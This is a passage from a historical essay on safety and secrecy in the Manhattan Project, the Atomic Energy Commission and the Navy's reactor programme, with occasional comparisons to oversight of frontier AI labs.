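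Feynman also describes telling a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos why they were punching numbers into calculating machines. Oppenheimer had to get special permission for this. The soldiers had finished three problems in nine months, and afterwards they finished nine in three months. Feynman credits the explanation, but he had also just replaced a supervisor who had lost interest in the work, so better management probably accounts for some of the improvement.

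### Health physics and the ignition of the atmosphere

The project handled some dangers well, notably everyday exposure to radiation. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, set up a health division there under the radiologist Robert Stone. Its doctors monitored workers' blood, its biologists studied the effects of radiation on animals, and its physicists measured radiation and helped design shielding. The physicists' speciality became known as health physics, a vague name that suited secret work. They gave workers film badges and pocket meters to record their exposure, and initially limited it to 0.1 roentgen a day.

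Unlike the staff at Oak Ridge, members of the health division knew what they were protecting people from and started work before engineers had finished designing the big reactors. They could also draw on research published before the war about the illnesses of women who swallowed radium while painting watch dials. The project used the radium limits based on those cases to estimate how much plutonium a worker could safely carry in the body. The wider medical programme has a much worse record in one respect, because its doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium.

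The scientists also investigated whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, a possibility Edward Teller raised at the Berkeley planning conference in the summer of 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at very high temperatures light nuclei can fuse, or join together, and release energy. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the heat might make their neighbours fuse too. Compton took the idea seriously at first. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his later recollection that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, soon concluded that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

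The surviving full analysis is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. They reasoned that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. They deliberately used worst-case assumptions for the gain, treating nitrogen nuclei as reacting whenever they came into contact and assuming that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure. They calculated the loss from how fast electrons in the hot air would radiate energy. Most of this radiation would escape without heating the next layer, because air is transparent to it.

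The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. The reaction dies out as long as this ratio is above one. It stays above one at every temperature but falls to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, which the report calls disquieting. According to the report, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of 57 metres to reach that point, and this would require the fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material even with perfect efficiency. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to *The atomic bomb*. In such a large volume of air, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more energy.

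"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" made a careful argument but still called "further work on the subject" highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. The paper dates from a year after the first test. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test, because the scientists had extrapolated further from known facts. Before the test, a small group of insiders had decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable.

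Outsiders could join the discussion only after the war. In early 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for work on high pressures, wrote a letter expressing his worry that an underwater test might ignite the sea. The letter reached Groves, and Bethe published an article that March explaining why neither air nor water could explode. In 1979, two weapons physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

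### Daghlian, Slotin and the Trinity fallout

The project's scientists were much less careful with experiments that could kill only themselves. To learn how much plutonium or uranium would sustain a chain reaction, they assembled pieces by hand and watched the neutron count rise. They compared this to tickling a dragon's tail.

Two experiments went wrong in the first half of 1945. In February, a larger burst than expected made blocks of uranium compound blister and swell. In June, water leaked into a box of enriched uranium and started a chain reaction that exposed the staff to radiation. They used the same uranium for experiments three days later. The laboratory did not count either event as a criticality accident because it did not yet have that category.

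On 21 August, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. He was working at night with only a guard present, against the laboratory's rules. He dropped a brick onto the core, quickly pushed it off, and died less than a month later. The laboratory then tightened its rules and discussed equipment to run such experiments remotely.

Louis Slotin, who took over the critical assemblies group late that year, continued to work by hand. Fermi reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he went on like this. On 21 May 1946, Slotin was showing the method to Alvin Graves, who was to succeed him, while several others watched. He held a beryllium shell just above the core that had killed Daghlian, keeping the gap open with only a screwdriver instead of the spacers the procedure called for. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin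 lifted the shell off at once but died nine days later.

*Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971), a table from the Atomic Energy Commission, lists the same cause for both accidents, "hand stacking reflector". Compartmentalization does not explain them, because Daghlian and Slotin worked at the project's most open site and understood the danger as well as anyone. Los Alamos scientists who later reviewed the accidents point to wartime pressure and to the difficulty of predicting how complicated assemblies would behave. Those factors may explain the near misses early in 1945, but Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months later. It is more likely that the staff had grown used to the risk.

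After Slotin's death, the laboratory required experimenters to leave the room and run experiments remotely, follow written procedures, and use two independent devices that could each stop the reaction. Only one later criticality experiment in the United States killed anyone. The laboratory could have introduced most of these measures after Daghlian died, if not earlier.

The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and its fallout endangered people who knew nothing about the test. About a month earlier, two Los Alamos theorists had calculated that the cloud could drop dangerous amounts of radioactive dust well beyond the site. James Nolan, a doctor at the laboratory, travelled to Oak Ridge to warn Groves, who reportedly asked whether he was some kind of newspaper propagandist. Groves nevertheless approved teams to measure radiation downwind, and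 soldiers stood by to evacuate residents.

Groves had orders to finish as soon as possible, and later testified that he had to save even a single day if he could. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay it by a day was to telephone him directly, "skipping all channels of every kind", but this instruction did not cover safety concerns.

The Army did not warn residents about the Trinity test or evacuate anyone, and it told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. Radiation teams found high readings about 20 miles away, and the next day they discovered a family living nearby in a house they hadn't known about. Five days after the test, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the dust had been a serious hazard over a wide area, and he recommended that any future test site have no inhabitants within about 150 miles. But the project did not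 systematically follow the health of the people who had been under the cloud.

Kodak, a private company, found some of the evidence by accident. After customers complained about fogged film, Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the fault to radioactive packaging made with river water at a mill in Indiana. He published his findings in 1949. Like Hugging Face in 2026, Kodak could investigate because its own property had been damaged.

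### Who read the scientists' warnings

By 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of its wartime work, and its scientists had time to discuss what the bomb would do to the world, but they were badly placed to influence the decision on its use. In May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members included James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Four senior project scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, formed its advisory panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without prior warning.

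The Chicago scientists completed their main statement ten days later. James Franck chaired the group of seven, which included Szilard and a doctor from the health division. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries.

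Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not get to see Stimson. Compton left it with Stimson's staff, with a note saying the report gave too little attention to the lives a quick end to the war might save. There is no good evidence that Stimson read it. On 16 June the scientific panel, of which Compton was a member, advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. It is unclear whether all four panel members had read the Franck Report by then. The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that Japan should get a warning.

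Szilard then tried to reach President Harry Truman directly with a petition. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. Szilard sent copies to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer discouraged Teller from circulating them.

The signatories sent the petition through official channels, partly to avoid any charge of breaking security. Compton gave it on 24 July to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves the next day, the same day the Army issued its order to use the bombs. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, then had it delivered to Stimson's office, which filed it. Truman was still in Europe and never saw it. The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard asked to publish the petition later that month, the Army classified it as secret,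 although it contained no technical information.

Faster delivery might not have changed the outcome, since most of Truman's senior advisers wanted to use the bomb. But the scientists could not find out whether anyone had considered their argument. Both documents passed through Compton, who ran their laboratory and sat on the panel advising the committee. The petition then went through Groves, who ran the programme it questioned.

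### Departures in 1945 and 1946

Few people left on principle during the war. The usual example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that this story is more complicated than it seems and notes that Rotblat did not tell it publicly until 1985. Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

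Peace had a much larger effect. The staff of Los Alamos soon fell from a wartime peak of more than 3,000 to around 1,000. Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945, and Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, replaced him. Many scientists had been on leave from universities that now wanted them back, and Slotin too had been planning to return to Chicago. Those who stayed faced poor housing and didn't know whether Congress would keep the laboratory or who would run it.

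The health physicists were partly an exception. Karl Morgan and Herbert Parker, who had started in Chicago's health division, stayed on to run radiation protection at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. Reactors and chemical plants needed them every day, whereas bomb theorists could easily find more interesting work at a university.

The scientists who left could speak more freely, although secrecy law still covered what they knew about the bomb. Veterans of the Chicago laboratory founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 1945. They and colleagues from other sites lobbied against a bill they feared would leave the military in control of atomic research. In 1946 Congress instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over Los Alamos in January 1947.

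## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1974: promoter and safety judge in one agency

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, secrets and safety specialists from the Army in January 1947. Five civilian commissioners ran it, but *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) points out that civilian direction did not mean looser government control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissionable material and every plant that made or used it, and everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors needed a security investigation. The Act also created "restricted data", a category of secret information that covered most of nuclear technology.

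In 1954 Congress decided that private companies should build nuclear power plants. A new Atomic Energy Act ended the government's monopoly on technical data and required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over part of the AEC's work. The Act also required the AEC to protect the public from radiation. The AEC now had to build weapons, promote a new industry and decide whether that industry's plants were safe enough to license.

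The same commissioners voted on whether to help a reactor project and whether to license it. The division that developed reactors also controlled research on reactor safety, so the licensing staff could not simply order an experiment when they doubted a design. In a sequel on the 1960s, also from the NRC, Walker writes that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

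A practical argument for the arrangement was that in 1954 nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have struggled to hire competent staff. Mazuzan and Walker describe the AEC's persistent effort to protect the public adequately without rules so rigid that they would stop the industry from growing. They wrote their official history for the NRC, but they say the NRC did not restrict their access to documents or their conclusions.

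Secrecy and the AEC's dual role as promoter and safety judge could each damage safety practice, and it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other. By the late 1950s most information about power reactors was unclassified, so officials who wanted to hide doubts about a reactor usually couldn't rely on classification to do it. Classification did its clearest damage in the AEC's first months, before there was any private industry to promote.

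### The plutonium injections and the Haywood memorandum

Between 1945 and 1947, Manhattan Project researchers injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to find out how the body retains and excretes it. They needed the data to set limits for weapons workers. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, judged the injections unethical in its *Conclusion* on them (1995). The researchers did not expect any patient to benefit, and the patients probably did not consent to this use. The committee could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient, and it accepted that the results still help to protect nuclear workers.

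Before the AEC began operating, Hymer Friedell, the project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, arguing that it contained nothing the existing rules kept secret. An AEC declassification officer overruled him in February 1947. The officer feared that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public and that, without proper legal documents, the government faced a "devastating lawsuit". The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments published this reasoning in *The AEC's Reaction*, from a document found at Oak Ridge nearly fifty years later.

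Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC soon made the decision a general rule. In a memorandum of 17 April 1947 to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification, he asked that the AEC release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that it classify documents on such work as secret. The Deseret News article *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted the instruction after the committee made it public. Haywood gave no national-security reason, although the committee acknowledged that some officials may have thought bad publicity itself endangered national security.

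Declassification staff applied the rule even to routine checks on plant workers, until another colonel told them that it covered only material deliberately put into the body. In September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, proposed classifying all documents with information about known medical or public health hazards, along with medical reports on criticality accidents like those that killed Daghlian and Slotin. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that in April 1949 public relations and insurance officials were still reviewing medical research before its release.

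These officials were partly trying to keep information from the workers it concerned. In December 1948 the AEC's insurance branch reviewed a study of changes in the blood of people exposed to low levels of gamma radiation. The branch objected that employees might lose confidence in the safety standards, and that unions might use the results to demand extra pay for hazardous work.

The AEC also responded to the injections by setting better rules. In two letters in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required a reasonable hope that an experimental treatment would help the patient. In the second, he also asked for "informed consent in writing". But the AEC did little to distribute these rules to its own researchers, and it allowed declassification only for experiments that met them. The seventeen injections that researchers had carried out before Wilson's letters did not meet them, so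 the worst cases stayed secret.

Scientists at several sites compiled the data from the plutonium injections in 1950. Their report became the basis for widespread safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971, after Patricia Durbin, who studied plutonium in the body, pressed for its release. When the AEC re-examined surviving patients in 1973, officials misled a patient's doctor and the families of dead patients by telling them the study concerned past medical treatment. The AEC investigated the injections internally in 1974.

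A newsletter reported on the experiments in 1976, and a magazine did so in 1981. Representative Edward Markey's House subcommittee covered them in *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), but the report had little effect. In November 1993 the Albuquerque Tribune identified some of the patients by name, which finally caused a scandal. At a press conference that December, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised to open the records and said that government radiation experiments since the 1940s had involved 600 to 800 people, according to IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' organisation.

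The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power cannot explain the decisions of 1947, because that duty began in 1954. AEC officials feared a lawsuit, as the managers of any hospital or company might, but unlike those managers, they could classify the evidence. An executive order of 1951 restricted classification to matters of national security, as the current rules do. This helped, and by 1955 less than 5 percent of the AEC's medical research was classified. But according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, officials sometimes told researchers that information was unclassified but should still be kept from the press. Officials had also said publicly in 1947 that only national security justified secrecy.

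### The reactor safeguards committee and the Fermi plant

The AEC set up an independent-minded group of reactor safety advisers in 1947, with Edward Teller as its first chairman. After a merger in 1953 it became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Its members were mostly scientists and engineers from outside the AEC who served part time. Teller thought the group was unpopular with others in the reactor programme.

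In 1950 the group proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor. The radius of the empty zone, in miles, was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, a typical size for large plants by the early 1970s, the radius would be about 17 miles. Few power companies could have bought that much land near their customers. Engineers instead enclosed reactors in strong containment buildings, and the AEC came to accept these as a substitute for distance.

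The committee came into conflict with the AEC in 1956. A group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison wanted to build the Enrico Fermi plant, a fast breeder reactor, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. A fast breeder runs on fast neutrons and can produce more fuel than it consumes, but if the fuel melts, it can in principle collapse into a more compact shape and speed up the chain reaction. The fuel of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955, and nobody yet fully understood why.

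On 6 June 1956 the committee told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the Fermi reactor could operate at that site without endangering the public, and it recommended more experiments. The AEC did not publish the report, but Commissioner Thomas Murray mentioned it to a congressional committee later that month. When Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked for a copy, the AEC offered it on condition that he keep it "administratively confidential". Anderson sent it back. The commissioners granted a construction permit on 4 August, over Murray's dissent.

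Nothing in the report needed to be classified, but the AEC treated it as internal advice. Public pressure against the plant came up in the commissioners' discussions, and they had a partner ready to spend private money on the sort of reactor Congress wanted. Keeping the report internal looks like a result of the AEC's double duty as promoter and safety judge, helped by habits of confidentiality from the weapons programme.

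The AEC had a serious defence. The committee had doubted whether the plant could operate safely, not whether it could be built safely. The permit was conditional, and the companies would need a separate operating licence after they had answered the committee's questions. Labour unions challenged the permit and won in an appeals court, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the two-step procedure by seven votes to two. Justices Douglas and Black, dissenting, reasonably warned that once a company had spent heavily on a plant, the AEC would find it hard to refuse the second permission. Allowing a frontier lab to train a very expensive model first and settle the safety questions later, before release, creates the same pressure to approve.

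Without waiting for the courts, Anderson used the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which he had co-sponsored to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, to change the safeguards committee's role. He secured provisions that gave the committee a basis in law, required it to review every power reactor application, and made its reports public. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice, but the public could now see when it did. The AEC's *City of Piqua, Ohio, Power Reactor Project*, a licensing decision on a small plant, cited the committee's report of July 1959.

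The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then reviewed the Fermi plant in stages. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) dealt with operation at no more than 1 megawatt of heat, a small fraction of the planned output. On 5 October 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added late in the design as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody and released no significant radiation outside the plant. The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) records a further review before the reactor could restart.

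The melted fuel did not cause the runaway reaction the committee had feared in 1956, so the accident does not prove the committee right. But Congress's remedy was still a good one, because it left the final decision with the AEC while making it much more awkward for the commissioners to overrule their experts. METR's right to report on Anthropic in 2026 has a similar purpose, although it comes from an agreement with the company rather than a law.

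### The accident study of 1957 and its update

The Price-Anderson Act also depended on an estimate of how much damage a reactor accident could do. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per plant, and companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The AEC asked its Brookhaven laboratory for the estimate, which appeared in March 1957 as the report WASH-740.

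Brookhaven's scientists considered a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of the fission products escaped into the air in unfavourable weather. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. If the containment held, the harm to the public would be slight. They could not calculate how likely the worst case was, so they reported experts' guesses, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

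The AEC published these alarming figures without much hesitation. At the time they helped its programme by showing Congress why the industry needed government insurance. The Act provided $500 million on top of the private cover, far less than the worst-case damage, and capped the industry's liability at the two amounts combined.

By 1964 the insurance law was coming up for renewal and companies were planning much larger reactors. The Joint Committee asked for an update, and the AEC's leaders hoped a better understanding of safety systems would lower the damage estimates. But a reactor with several times the power contains several times the radioactive material. Brookhaven's scientists also saw no sound basis for assuming the containment would survive a melted core. Their working papers gave a worst case of about 45,000 deaths and contamination of an area as large as Pennsylvania.

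The AEC did not finish or publish the study. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957 but that its consequences could be worse. He gave no figures. Congress renewed the insurance law that year. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, after a lawyer for environmental groups demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. They showed that officials and industry representatives had discussed how publication would affect the nuclear business.

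Officials had a reasonable technical objection to publishing the update, because a death toll without a credible probability is a poor measure of risk, and newspapers would certainly have printed the death toll. But officials could have explained the assumptions, as they had in 1957. The more convincing explanation for withholding it is that a frightening estimate had helped the industry in 1957 and would have hurt it in 1965. Secrecy law did not require officials to withhold the update, which was not a classified weapons document.

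Its disappearance also kept independent engineers from debating Brookhaven's finding about containment, and the safeguards committee had to raise the problem again in 1966. The AEC then appointed a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge. In 1967 the task force expressed confidence in emergency cooling systems but acknowledged that if those systems failed, a melting core could breach the containment.

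The AEC published a draft of its next large accident study in August 1974, this time with calculated probabilities. By November, Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had co-written a rebuttal for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club. Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, reported their claim that the AEC had seriously underestimated the hazards. A later official review praised the study's method but found that it greatly understated the uncertainty, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The 1965 update could not be corrected in this way while it remained unpublished.

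### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman was an unlikely opponent of the AEC. As a young chemist he had prepared some of the first plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and in 1963 the AEC asked him to set up a biomedical programme at its Livermore laboratory in California. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, worked with him there on the effects of radiation, and the AEC funded both men's work.

In October 1969 they told an engineering symposium that the federal limit on the public's average radiation exposure was ten times too high. The limit was 0.17 rads a year, not counting natural and medical radiation. A rad measures absorbed radiation, and for gamma rays it is practically the same as a rem, which measures biological effect.

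They reasoned, roughly, that a person exposed at the limit would receive about 5 rads in thirty years. If each rad raised the cancer rate by about 1 percent, the rate would rise by about 5 percent. Around 320,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so this would eventually mean 16,000 more cases annually. They later doubled the assumed risk per rad and arrived at 32,000 deaths, which *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, in The Nation, describes as a worst case. Gofman later told Mother Earth News that they had found the risk to be 20 times worse than the official estimates.

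AEC officials answered that the calculation described a situation that would never arise, because nuclear plants gave the average American a tiny fraction of 0.17 rads and the limit was a ceiling rather than a target. They also objected to estimating the effects of low doses from data on people who had received much higher ones, such as survivors of the atomic bombs, since the body might repair damage from small, slow doses more effectively. Gofman and Tamplin replied that if the industry would never need such a high limit, the government could lower it without harming the industry.

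The AEC partly conceded the last argument. In 1971 it proposed design targets that would keep exposure near a plant to about 1 percent of the existing limit for an individual. Gofman's testimony to Congress had helped prompt a review by the National Academy of Sciences. In 1972 the Academy's panel estimated that exposure at the 0.17 limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most probably about 6,000. The panel called the limit unnecessarily high.

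Gofman and Tamplin's higher figure was therefore about five times the panel's best estimate. If about 200 million Americans had each received 0.17 rem a year, their combined dose would have been 34 million person-rem a year. Since 1990, international authorities have used a risk of roughly 5 percent per sievert, or 500 deaths per million person-rem. At that rate, the combined dose would cause 17,000 deaths, which is close to Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate of 16,000 and about half their later one. This calculation depends on extrapolating from higher doses, which some radiation scientists reject. The AEC was still right that nobody's actual exposure was near the limit.

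Gofman and Tamplin fared worse than their policy recommendation. According to an account in The Nation that was sympathetic to Gofman, the AEC cut the funds for twelve of Tamplin's thirteen staff in 1972 and later threatened the $250,000 that paid for Gofman's cancer research. The National Cancer Institute turned down his application for replacement funding, and he returned to the University of California at Berkeley. Livermore's managers and the AEC denied punishing dissent. Gofman had also moved some way from scientific criticism, calling the licensing of a nuclear plant "random premeditated murder".

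The AEC had recruited Gofman to study this subject, and it cut the funding after he used the results to criticise its rules, although a funding agency does not have to keep supporting a group whose work it thinks poor. No classification was involved, and the two men could publish and testify freely, but their employer could still leave them without the staff to continue their research.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

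Once the AEC accepted that a melting core could breach the containment, the safety of a large plant depended heavily on preventing the core from melting. After operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, at first with about 7 percent of the reactor's full power, or about 210 megawatts in a 3,000-megawatt reactor. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel get hot enough to react with steam and produce more heat.

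In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling after a pipe break, using a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the broken pipe. The tests showed that the computer calculations used to license reactors could be badly wrong, though they did not show that a real system would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size, shape and plumbing.

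The AEC was slow to publicise the result, but word reached the press. On 29 June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that set a maximum temperature for the fuel tubes and specified how companies should calculate it. Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford attacked the criteria on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, and opponents of individual plants began using their work. At one AEC licensing hearing, a lawyer for local opponents brought Ford to help question the witnesses.

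The AEC held a single national hearing to avoid repeating the same argument at every plant. It ran, with long breaks, from 27 January 1972 to July 1973. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the members of the hearing board were AEC employees. The board heard from the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utility companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall's organisation provided the coalition's technical expertise.

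*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Ford, 2019) opens with a statement by one of the critics, who recalls their surprise at how close the views of staff at Oak Ridge and the Idaho station were to their own. The critics had expected to face a united nuclear establishment. Under questioning, Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge specialist in fuel tubes, named more than two dozen colleagues who shared doubts about the criteria. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had already warned internally that nobody could predict the performance of the cooling systems well enough to justify licensing, and the hearing made their objections public.

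Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, was worried too. He had helped develop the type of reactor in question and, as Mazuzan and Walker recount, had told the Senate in 1945 that atomic power "can cure as well as kill". In February 1972 he wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had tested against full-scale experiments. Weinberg later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the Joint Committee, told him that if he was so concerned about safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. He lost his job as director at the end of 1973, although he had also quarrelled with the AEC over which kind of reactor to develop.

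The AEC's official position did not reflect what the experts thought. They had not been under a secrecy order, but their superiors controlled their budgets and did not ask for their opinion. Milton Shaw, who headed reactor development, ran both the breeder programme and safety research, and he moved money from research on ordinary reactors to the breeder. His position was similar to that of the vice president whom OpenAI put in charge of both research and safety in 2026. Shaw knew a great deal about reactors and was famously strict about engineering quality, but he was a poor judge of whether to investigate doubts about existing plants with money he wanted for the breeder.

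The hearing exposed the disagreement because the critics could demand documents and question named engineers under oath. An ordinary outside review based on the AEC's written submissions would probably have missed it. The same experts might have spoken just as frankly in a classified hearing, but Ford, Kendall and the citizens' groups would not have been there to question them, and no cleared participant had as strong a reason to do so.

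In December 1973 the AEC adopted final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit for the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. The critics considered these changes inadequate. Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth had already sued over the twenty plants the AEC had licensed under the interim rules, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes. They wanted the plants shut down or run at lower power. In May 1975 an appeals court found that the AEC had not acted arbitrarily in refusing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

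Later experiments mostly supported the AEC on the physics. From 1978, engineers in Idaho ran tests on a small working reactor and found that the fuel stayed considerably cooler than the official calculations predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic methods. But the dissenting experts were right that not enough was known in 1972. The AEC had licensed plants with a confidence it could not yet justify, and it needed the research its critics were asking for to find out that the cooling systems probably worked.

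### The split of 1974

The AEC tried several times to separate its two roles within one agency. In 1961 it had its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programmes. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that it should no longer expect the AEC to fight its political battles. In 1973 his successor, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. These changes were improvements, but the same commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and safety. In September 1974 Carl Hocevar, who worked on the cooling calculations in Idaho, resigned publicly so that he could criticise the AEC freely.

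President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with two agencies, on 11 October 1974. Both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors and had its own research office. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the weapons programme, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

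The safety controversies made the split easier to justify, but energy policy was also a cause. Arab states had cut off oil exports to the United States in 1973, and the government wanted one agency to deal with all kinds of energy. A congressional committee report on the bill lists consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and improving the regulation of nuclear power as its second. An energy agency that also licensed nuclear plants would have had an even more obvious conflict of interest than the Commission had.

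NRC's *History* describes the AEC's double task of promoting atomic energy and judging its safety as difficult from the start. Separation did not change habits immediately, since most of the new regulators had worked for the AEC. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. But the NRC could now refuse a licence without damaging a programme of its own.

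The split also left the NRC without general authority over the government's nuclear weapons plants, where secrecy was strongest. The agency that ran them continued to judge their safety itself, mostly out of public view, and Congress did not create an outside oversight board for the plants until 1988.

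## The US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes

The Navy's reactor programme is probably the strongest evidence that safety practice can survive in secret government work. In 2003 the Navy had 103 reactors, as many as the whole US civilian power industry, and the admiral in charge of them told Congress that they had never had a reactor accident. Judging by the AEC's history, the programme's arrangements should have led to a worse record. The reactors stayed outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority, and the law that set up the 1988 oversight board also left them out. Most of their engineering is secret, and the office that builds them also judges whether they are safe.

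The Navy has two safety programmes and runs them differently. An office called Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear plants, while SUBSAFE exists to stop submarines from flooding. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia used both as models for NASA.

### How Naval Reactors works

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded Naval Reactors in 1948. The Navy would operate the ships but the Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear research, so he obtained authority in both. He stayed for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved this dual authority in an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law. The director is now a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and also holds a senior post in the Energy Department. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, given while Bowman was director, describes this role.

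The director of Naval Reactors has the longest fixed term of any position in the US military, so a director who approves a weak design may well still be in office when its problems appear. The director is also responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from research to disposal. The project managers work for the director too, so pressure over budgets and schedules does not come from a separate office.

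According to NASA (2003), about 380 people work at the organization's headquarters, 300 of them engineers. Two contractor-operated laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in New York State, design the reactors and do no other work. The companies that run them receive a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early. When one laboratory leads a design, the other reviews it.

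The director interviews every engineer who applies to headquarters, and many of those he hires stay for their whole careers. In 2003 the senior managers averaged more than 25 years' experience in the programme. An engineer who works on a new component may still be responsible for it years later, when it is at sea, and so has a good reason not to leave problems for a successor.

Suppose a laboratory wants to change a pump. Its engineers must write a recommendation without first finding out what headquarters would like to hear, and must include any dissenting opinions. An engineer at headquarters drafts a reply and circulates it to every section the change affects. The director gets a copy on pink paper and can put any letter on hold. If the engineers can't agree, those who object write a dissent, and the director hears both sides before he decides.

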